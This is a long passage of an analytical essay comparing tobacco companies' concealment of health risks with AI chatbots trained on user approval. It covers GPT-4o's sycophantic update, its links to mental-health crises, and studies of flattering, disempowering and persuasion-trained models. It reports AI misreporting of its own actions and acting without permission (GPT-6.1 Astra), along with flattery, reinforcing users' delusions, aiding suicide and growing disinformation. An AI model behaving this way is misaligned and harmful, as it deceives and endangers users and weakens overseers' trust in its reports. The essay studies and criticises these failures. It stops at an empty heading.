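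How far this defeats Calfee's argument depends on how much smokers compensate and on the ratio of tar to nicotine. *More Co-Conspirators in the Light Cigarette 'Fraud'*, an opinion article in Reason, reports that studies generally find smokers make up only part of the difference, and that the effect on health is unclear. In the *Illusion of filtration* figures, a Salem gave off 18.7 milligrams of particulate matter for each milligram of nicotine in 1960 and 13.6 in 1970, so someone who compensated completely would still have taken in about a quarter less particulate matter. By 1990, however, the ratio had risen to 16.

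Lower tar could also do harm by persuading worried smokers that they did not need to quit. Smoking fell steeply in 1953 and 1954, while companies were competing on health through fear campaigns that told people smoking was dangerous. In the tar derby, they competed by lowering tar figures, which smokers took as a measure of safety. The figures overstated the improvement by an amount that smokers could not know. Sales reached a record in 1960, after more than two years of the derby.

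### The companies' agreements with each other

In December 1953, the heads of the largest tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to respond to the cancer research. They agreed not to advertise any brand as safer than the others, according to court records cited by The Washington Times (2009). The following month, all the large companies except Liggett published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers across the country. They disputed the evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, promised to help pay for research and set up a joint committee to direct it.

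The federal government sued the companies in 1999 under a racketeering law, arguing that the 1953 agreement was part of a decades-long fraud. The companies denied that they had agreed not to compete on health. They said that public criticism and the FTC had ended health claims in advertising, and that the government's own expert, Jeffrey Harris, conceded that such advertising continued after the meeting. They also argued that companies with such an agreement would not have fought the tar derby.

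Calfee's history supports them on the timing, because fear advertising ran through 1954. But companies can make an agreement and then break it. Calfee expected this to happen unless the government enforced the agreement, since each small firm gains by breaking it. The companies may have wanted silence about health in 1953 and got it only when the FTC issued its guides.

The government also alleged that the companies had a "gentlemen's agreement" about research. Under it, a company that discovered how to make a safer cigarette would share the discovery with the others, which would remove most of the reward for finding one. The companies would also not test their commercial cigarettes on live animals in their own American laboratories, which would keep each company from learning how dangerous its cigarettes were.

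The companies admitted some of the facts about sharing but gave a different reason for them. In 1968 they had told Wilbur Cohen, the federal health secretary, that they had informally agreed to share any method of making a safer cigarette, and they were about to join a government research programme with the same aim. They accepted that some employees may have believed there was an agreement on animal testing, but denied that one existed. They said they had done biological research in their own laboratories and through contractors.

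Liggett came closest to competing on health through the design of the cigarette itself. In 1953, researchers produced tumours on mice by painting tar on their skin. The industry dismissed the result, but Liggett secretly hired scientists to repeat the experiment, and they confirmed it. *Trial May Shed Light On Demise Of 'Safer' Cigarette*, a newspaper story reposted by the Media Awareness Project, reports that Liggett then spent more than $15 million and tested over 200 additives to find one that made smoke less carcinogenic. The search led to palladium, a metal used in car exhausts, and to an experimental cigarette called XA, which Liggett never sold.

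To advertise XA, Liggett would have had to explain what was wrong with its other cigarettes. That alone could have discouraged the company, although people often cite XA as proof that the industry suppressed a safer product. At trial, the tobacco companies pointed out that the government's witness on the subject, Michele Bloch, did not know whether anyone could make a less hazardous cigarette.

### The 2006 ruling and the 1998 settlement

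Judge Gladys Kessler, who decided *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006) without a jury, found that the companies had defrauded consumers in "most, but not all" of the ways the government alleged. They had begun a joint campaign in the 1950s to deny the link between smoking and disease, even though they acknowledged it in their own documents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, Kessler found that the companies had suppressed research, destroyed documents and manipulated nicotine to keep people addicted. She also found that they had misled people about "light" cigarettes to discourage them from quitting.

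But she held that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately chose not to market less hazardous cigarettes. The reason XA was abandoned therefore remains in dispute. The court's findings support the narrower conclusion that the companies jointly hid what they knew about the danger.

Kessler did not hold Liggett liable. CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* reports that the company had left the conspiracy in 1997, helped officials investigate the others, and had only 2.4% of the market. Calfee's reasoning about advertising may apply here too, because the smallest company had the least to lose if the industry's reputation collapsed.

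An appeals court largely upheld the ruling in 2009, calling the companies' statements "deceits perpetrated with knowledge of their falsity" (quoted in *Compromise or Capitulation?*). Kessler had banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. The first corrections did not appear in newspapers and on television until November 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*. The government had also sought $280 billion in past profits, but an earlier appeal had prevented Kessler from ordering the companies to give them up.

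By then the companies had already settled with 46 states. Under the *Master Settlement Agreement* of 1998, they agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years and accepted bans on cartoon characters, most outdoor advertising and marketing aimed at young people. They also closed their joint research council and their lobbying body, and opened millions of pages of internal documents to the public. Much of what historians know about ammonia and Marlboro comes from documents released through such litigation.

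The settlement restricted some kinds of marketing, and the companies shifted spending to others. *Reported awareness of tobacco advertising and promotion in China* puts American tobacco advertising at $8.24 billion in 1999, up 22.3% in a year. Spending on newspaper advertisements rose by 73% and on direct mail by almost 64%. The companies told Kessler that the settlement made further fraud unlikely. In 2004 she refused to end the case on that ground, and in 2006 she found that they were still likely to break the law.

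### Why smokers could not punish the companies

In Winter's argument about company law, investors could recognize a harm, pay less for the shares and sell. Five features of the cigarette market made it hard for smokers to do anything similar. Plaintiffs have since looked for the same features in chatbots.

Cigarettes were addictive, so a smoker who learned of the danger could not simply stop buying them. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* recounts that Philip Morris still rejected the word "addictive" in 1994, arguing that smoking should not count as an addiction because it does not intoxicate people. Privately, in a 1995 presentation, its scientists treated nicotine as one of several causes of smoking, alongside psychological and social ones.

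The **harm from smoking came late**, so someone who changed brands in 1957 could notice the taste at once but would not learn for decades whether the change had protected her from cancer. The delay also hurt any company with a safer cigarette, because the FTC asked for proof that could not yet exist.

The companies **hid what they knew**. Philip Morris measured ammonia in Project MIX, its study of how additives affect cigarette smoke. *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered* found that the published report left out the ammonia results. Internal reports showed higher ammonia in smoke from some of the test cigarettes. Those cigarettes also produced more smoke particles, and adjusting for the extra particles shrank or reversed most of the ammonia increases.

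The industry **recruited the young**, who could replace customers who quit or died. *Bringing you the best* recounts that in 1956 a market research firm advised Britain's Imperial Tobacco to aim its advertising at people aged about 15 to 23, and to show that athletes and other healthy-looking people smoked. In the American case, the companies denied marketing to the young. Kessler found "beyond any reasonable doubt" that they had marketed to people aged 21 and under, in a passage quoted in ASH's *10th Anniversary of Landmark Ruling* (2016).

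Finally, cigarette companies offered smokers **little competition on safety**. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, firms that act together can serve users better because they stop using addictive features to take attention from one another. Cigarette companies instead acted together to protect total sales by keeping quiet about disease. The FTC's bans of 1955 and 1960, though meant to stop deception, had much the same effect. A worried smoker in 1961 could still change brands, but she could no longer learn from advertisements which ones had less tar.

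## ChatGPT's GPT-4o: a model trained on user approval

OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and made it the default model. Over the next year, the company released five major updates aimed at the model's personality and helpfulness. Users could not see how OpenAI had trained it.

### Training on users' choices

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. It did this millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of the choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization", according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted on ziyunli's personal website. Unlike professional raters, who can take time to check an answer, users in the middle of a conversation usually pick the one that reads better.

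Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that user signals significantly raised the number of daily users on OpenAI's internal dashboards. One person who worked on the model called it "a 'wow' bump". But pre-release versions that relied heavily on these signals showed little improvement on OpenAI's own tests of science and reasoning, according to the passage quoted by ziyunli. These results show that OpenAI could make ChatGPT much more popular without making it noticeably better at hard problems. They don't prove that users were worse off, since a clearer or kinder answer can be a real improvement that a science test misses.

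In earlier years, every big upgrade to ChatGPT's underlying model had brought a surge in use. Several employees told The Information that in 2025, gains in the model's intelligence no longer seemed to matter to most ChatGPT users. If users can't tell a better reasoner from a worse one, a firm that wants more users will work on what they do notice, such as tone. Some staff warned that overusing signals of user approval could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates because GPT-4o had done so well.

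### The April 2025 update

OpenAI engineers built many versions of GPT-4o for an April 2025 update, each with a slightly different training recipe. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose among them, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

OpenAI first picked a handful of versions that scored best for intelligence and safety, then A/B tested them on some of its users. Users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

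Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH by hand in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The team thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly, and it opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released HH anyway, completing the rollout on Friday 25 April.

Users immediately began complaining. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring a version from late March known as GG.

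People liked HH in the test and mocked it a few days later, perhaps partly because a person in an A/B test sees only her own conversations, and praise for her own idea can seem deserved. After the launch, users could compare examples and see that the chatbot was praising everyone. The loudest critics were also not a random sample of users, so many others may have continued to like HH.

GG was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that more than one recent update had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI kept GG because it had improved ChatGPT's performance in mathematics, science and coding. Public ridicule therefore removed the most obvious flattery within days, but a milder form remained the default for hundreds of millions of people.

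### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) found this explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed the much fuller account that followed on 2 May.

That account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

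A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the signal from clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks count for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. Once clicks count for more than a third, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though the scores on each signal are unchanged.

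OpenAI also explained why it had gone ahead with the release. Its automated tests and A/B tests looked good, and its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly" off, but the company sided with the users who had tried it, which it later described as "the wrong call."

The two published accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up its Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. Both could be true if nobody brought up the Slack discussion in the formal review. The discrepancy matters because overruling a correct diagnosis is a less forgivable mistake for a manager than overruling a vague unease.

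OpenAI could also have tested for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test in 2022, and OpenAI's own guidelines for its models already discouraged the behavior.

The company promised several changes:

- It would test for sycophancy before each release.
- It would treat deception, hallucination (stating invented things as fact), unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had used tests of deception and hallucination mostly to track progress.
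- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model early and comment on it.
- It would announce small updates too, with their known limitations.

OpenAI had also said on 29 April that it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it used feedback. This addresses the cause more directly than an extra test does, but long-term satisfaction is slow and expensive to measure, while users provide millions of clicks every day.

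### Harm that the measurements missed

In March 2025, a month before HH, Altman and other executives received a wave of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way nobody ever had. The OpenAI team that investigated misuse was looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, and nobody was yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

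The same month, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published research based on a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. On average, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Judged by daily use alone, they would have looked like the company's best customers. The finding doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because lonely or unwell people may turn to a chatbot more.

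The safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and lacked rigor, and the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea made no progress for months.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. An accountant in New York came to believe that he lived in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto thought he had found a formula that would break the internet. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March and killed himself in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical help with suicide. His parents sued in August, and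 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

These crises ran through the spring and summer, while HH was live for only a few days, so withdrawing it could not have prevented most of them. A collection of cases also cannot show how many of these people would have fallen ill without a chatbot. After August, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed a potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The company had not looked for such signs in the spring, so it is hard to know whether the numbers had risen or fallen.

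### What OpenAI says it optimizes

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025) that it cares less about "time spent or clicks" than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It said that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. That day, it also introduced reminders to take a break and described work with more than 90 physicians on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress.

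OpenAI also wrote that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Return visits were one of the measures on which HH had won. A company that ignores time spent can therefore still choose a flattering model if flattery makes people more likely to return.

OpenAI began measuring how often people used ChatGPT before most of its competitors launched. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to do this. Some colleagues, who were used to judging their work by how impressive a demonstration was, asked why usage mattered.

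### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

Three days after that statement, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered less and pushed back against delusions. That October, psychiatrists at Stanford and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

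Many users disliked GPT-5 because they found it cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had planned to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but within days Altman restored it for paying customers. He added that the company would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

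Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) reports that making the model less sycophantic reduced engagement, and that ChatGPT's usage had levelled off since the summer. The columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, but OpenAI's own managers reached a similar view in October.

### Code Orange and code red

That month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. Around the same time, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Customers could now choose a friendlier personality for the chatbot, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it.

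Google released Gemini 3 in November to wide praise for its answers, writing and code, and its new image generator spread across social media. The Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) cites figures showing that visits to Gemini's website rose 14% in November, to 1.35 billion, while visits to ChatGPT's fell from about 6 billion to 5.84 billion. November is a day shorter than October, which is enough to explain ChatGPT's decline, so its daily traffic was roughly flat while Gemini's grew quickly.

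On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red". His memo called for better speed, reliability and personalization, AP reported. To free up staff, he delayed advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and AI agents for health and shopping, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's Sam Altman issues 'code red' to bolster ChatGPT's quality*. The effort was to last eight weeks. OpenAI had declared code reds before to concentrate staff on one goal, its research chief Mark Chen said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

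Defenders of competition would predict a decision like the delay to advertising. OpenAI was counting on the revenue but postponed it to improve a product that customers might otherwise leave. GPT-5.2, released ten days later, was 38% less prone to factual errors by the company's count. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, said the model had been in development for months but that the code red had brought extra resources to the launch.

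But the memo also told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which Schechner and colleagues describe as a call to rely more on the source of training data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of using this data and could now benefit from it. He may have been right, since OpenAI by then had tests for sycophancy that it had lacked in April. Personalization, which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations and mirror a person's tone, carries a related risk. OpenAI had noted in May that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

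Despite this effort, ChatGPT missed OpenAI's target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and the company still had trouble keeping subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and newer models offered adjustable warmth and enthusiasm, which the company had added in response to people who missed GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that about 100,000 users remained, assuming 100 million people used ChatGPT each day. The Times' figure of hundreds of millions would imply several times as many. Because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, its share among people who could choose it was probably higher than 0.1%.

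Users protested again, sending thousands of messages about GPT-4o during a live podcast with Altman. Some tried to build copies at home, using the version that OpenAI still sold to developers. Writing about chatbots saying "I love you", one user said, "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it." According to OpenAI, business and education customers kept access to the model in their custom chatbots until 3 April.

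The campaign was still going in October 2026, when 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) described a proposal that OpenAI publish the trained model so that people could run it themselves. By then OpenAI had scheduled the oldest version available to developers for shutdown on 23 October.

Many campaigners had plainly reflected on their attachment to the model and still wanted it, so their devotion does not prove dependence. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought that isolated or neurodivergent people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, while others could grieve its loss as they would a friend's. Both groups would sign the same petition, so a count of signatures would not separate them.

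### Sycophancy in the 2026 models

The evidence on newer models is mixed. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Губайловский reports on a Stanford study of how the known flaws of language models have changed over the years. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invent references. Three flaws grew worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. We would expect this pattern if developers fix the faults that annoy customers faster than the ones that please them. But the study covers language models in general, so it cannot show whether OpenAI's changes worked.

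Most of the evidence about ChatGPT in particular is informal. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong. Some users still consider its flattery as bad as ever, but five tests in TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* suggested otherwise. According to TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M found that repeated pushing could get chatbots to accept even that the Earth is flat, but the university says AI companies have made substantial changes since the study.

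OpenAI has blocked at least one launch over behaviour, as it promised to do in 2025. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become worse in two ways (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*). The model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Customers who use a model to run software have good reason to object to both faults, so this was an easier test of the promise than blocking a model that users adore would be.

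### Which decisions competition explains

Competition best explains what OpenAI did in the last three months of 2025. Turley cited it as the reason for the Code Orange, and OpenAI declared the code red two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. Without a fast-growing rival, OpenAI would have had less reason to seek a 5% increase in daily users by a fixed date or to postpone advertising.

Competition accounts less well for the release of HH. OpenAI said that users liked the model, and a company with no rivals that chose between versions by approval and return visits would have chosen the same one. Such a company would still want subscribers to renew and would still have investors to satisfy, and OpenAI needed billions of dollars from its investors. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a monopolist also makes its service more addictive when users have attention to spare. Rivals may have given OpenAI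 more reason not to delay, but it would have had to choose between its staff's judgment and its user data even without them.

The return of GPT-4o falls between these cases. No competitor could offer the same model, but a disappointed subscriber could cancel and spend her $20 a month elsewhere. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for paying subscribers.

OpenAI's earlier work with Replika, a companion app (a chatbot sold mainly for friendship, romance or role-play), offers a rough comparison. OpenAI began supplying its technology to Replika in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI's researchers grew worried about users who said they needed their companions to manage depression. The two firms stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, later said of some of the harm to users, "Not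 only foreseeable, it was foreseen." In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would lift the ban for adults. Altman's stated reason was that the safeguards had improved, but the commercial stakes had also changed, since OpenAI now had hundreds of millions of customers of its own and Google was gaining on it.

A race to the bottom also requires rivals to copy one another. OpenAI gained users by training on their approval, and returned to the method under pressure, but Google was gaining on it with better answers and images. The clearest case of one firm following another is the test for sycophancy, which Anthropic had in 2022 and OpenAI added to its release checks in 2025. OpenAI made the change after its users spent a weekend mocking ChatGPT, not because it was losing customers to Anthropic.

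## Experiments and leaderboards: what users' approval rewards

OpenAI's users preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o in a private test, but the company has published little about it. Researchers have since published experiments on whether flattery changes people's judgement and whether people like it even if it does. On public leaderboards, rival developers also compete for the same people's votes, which was mostly not the case with GPT-4o.

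### Flattering advice about quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots side with the person asking. They gave 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or planned to do. Then they counted the answers that explicitly endorsed the person's action. On average, the models endorsed it 49% more often than humans did. Even when someone described harmful conduct, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document, 47% of the answers that took a side approved of it.

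Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they are in the wrong. The Decoder gives the example of someone who hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues tested models on 2,000 posts from this forum in which readers had judged the writer to be at fault. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because answering at random would have produced about 50%. The ordinary requests for advice are a better test because human advisers also approved of many of those actions, and the models still approved much more often.

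The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with Reddit users that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The team randomly assigned whether the chatbot took their side.

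People who discussed a real conflict with the flattering chatbot were more certain that they were right than the other group, by about one point on a scale from 1 to 7, or 25%. They were also 10% less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined quarrels, where belief in being right was 62% and 43% higher and willingness to take these steps was 28% and 21% lower. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

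People nevertheless preferred the flattering replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the real conversations, they trusted the flattering chatbot 8% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not make it less persuasive. Whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral also made no difference to how they judged the quarrel.

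Many participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", and they used such words about as often for it as for the critical one, according to a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). People who mistake flattery for impartiality resemble the naive users in Banchio and colleagues' model.

The preprint also gives the chatbots' instructions, which limit what the experiment can prove. The researchers told the flattering chatbot to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A balanced adviser might have pleased people more than either, but the researchers didn't test one because, they explain, readers often took neutral replies as approval.

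Also, no independent person judged who was right in the real conflicts. The researchers had asked for ambiguous ones, so the flattering chatbot may have reassured some people who had done nothing wrong, and the critical one may have led others to apologize needlessly. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because Reddit's readers had already judged who was right.

The main limitation of these ratings as evidence about competition is that each person used only one chatbot, once. As in OpenAI's A/B test, nobody compared the flattering and critical versions side by side or reported back a month later. The ratings show what a firm would learn from a short test of its own product, but not that an honest chatbot would lose customers to a flattering one once people had tried both.

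### What people rate highly and what they regret

Anthropic has looked for similar effects in ordinary use of its chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead a person to believe something false, adopt a moral judgement that was not really their own, or act against their own values. They call this *disempowerment potential* because a single conversation rarely shows what the person went on to do.

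In some conversations, users believed that intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude told them this was "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users and advised waiting three or four hours before sending them. The most common severe problem, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Moderate and severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software development.

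Sharma and colleagues then analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three risks, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

The pattern changed when the conversation showed signs that harm had followed. People who had adopted a false belief, and sometimes acted on it, still rated Claude above average, but people whose actions or moral judgements had gone against their own values rated it well below average. For example, some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

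This fits Winter's argument that investors punish harms they can recognize. A user who regrets a message knows what went wrong and can click thumbs-down, but one whom Claude has convinced of a conspiracy thinks the chatbot has helped. A firm that trained on these clicks would learn to avoid the first mistake and repeat the second.

The method itself produces part of this contrast, because the classifier often treated expressions of regret as evidence that an action had gone against someone's values, and we would expect people who complain to a chatbot to rate it badly. The ratings also cover whole conversations and come only from people who chose to give them, and we don't know how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues checked the classifier against human ratings, and more than 95% of its labels fell within one step of the human label on a four-step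 scale. That is a lenient standard, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the differences between groups.

High ratings for bad advice do not have to make a model worse, because the developer decides what to train on. The team tested one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 requests designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger groups of them. If the reward model had tended to score disempowering answers higher, their share of the selected answers would have risen as the groups grew, but it hardly changed. The reward model did not push Claude towards such answers, as raw clicks might have, but it did not push Claude away from them either.

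The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why. The rise began around the time Anthropic released new models but continued for months afterwards. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

### Models trained to win customers and voters

Companies can also use language models to write advertisements, campaign statements and social media posts, and then train the models on what audiences prefer. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this process and found that models often became less truthful as they became more persuasive. The title comes from an essay in which the god Moloch symbolizes competition that leaves everyone worse off.

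1. A model received a product description from Amazon, the biography of a political candidate or a news article. It wrote two sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, under instructions to stay truthful.
2. Twenty simulated people compared the two texts, gave their thoughts and chose one. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, played all twenty, using a different biography for each.
3. Training made the model more likely to write texts like the one that most of the audience had chosen. In a second method, called *text feedback*, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts.
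4. The trained model competed against its untrained self on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o checked the texts of both for false or harmful content.

El and Zou report that a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

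"Sales" here means how often the simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch, not actual purchases. The sales and election figures each pair a gain from one training run with an increase in harmful behavior from another. The run with the 6.3% sales gain had only 5.7% more deceptive marketing, while the 14.0% increase came from a run with a 5.9% sales gain. The table pairs each gain with the increase in harmful behavior from the same run. Two untrained copies of a model would each win 50% of the time.

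| Task and model | Training method | Win rate after training | Problem | Share of texts before | Share after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Audience's choices | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
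| Elections, Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | Populist rhetoric | 23.02% | 24.97% | +8.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | Harmful encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16.3% |
| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The best-known figures, those for sales, are the least secure. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is relative to a low starting rate, so it amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times, and the whole increase comes from one run. The other two found misrepresentation in 2.54% of pitches both before and after training. The win rate rose by about 60 per thousand, so false claims cannot explain most of the gain in appeal unless GPT-4o missed a great many of them.

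The rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media is much larger and appeared in all three checks. One source article reported that a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta had killed at least 78 people. The untrained model gave no number, while the model trained with text feedback wrote that 80 had died. More specific posts may be more persuasive, and training for persuasion does not itself reward accuracy. But Llama, given the same task and method, won more often and spread less disinformation.

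The results also depended on who was in the simulated audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with short profiles listing traits such as age, income and education, the models still won more often after training. Misrepresentation rose by 18.0% on average and populist rhetoric by 19.3%, but disinformation in elections did not change and harmful encouragement fell by 5.7%. Training on approval can therefore make a model less truthful, but it does not always do so.

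Simulated customers predicted what real people like. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the sales pitches from the Llama model trained with text feedback 520 times, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% win rate in the simulation. But they never received the products. In one pitch, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A real buyer who received a hard plastic case could return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that real users might punish made-up claims this way. Voters have fewer chances to punish them, and people reading about a distant bombing have almost none.

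Both models were small, with about 8 billion parameters each, and larger ones might more easily persuade without inventing anything. The experiment is also weaker evidence about rivalry than its title implies. The model learned from contests between its own drafts, so a company without competitors could train its advertising in the same way. Competition would matter by putting a company at a disadvantage if it refrained while its rivals went ahead.

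A supplier can limit such training for all its customers. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company rejected the job because it involved election content. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### How votes become a rating

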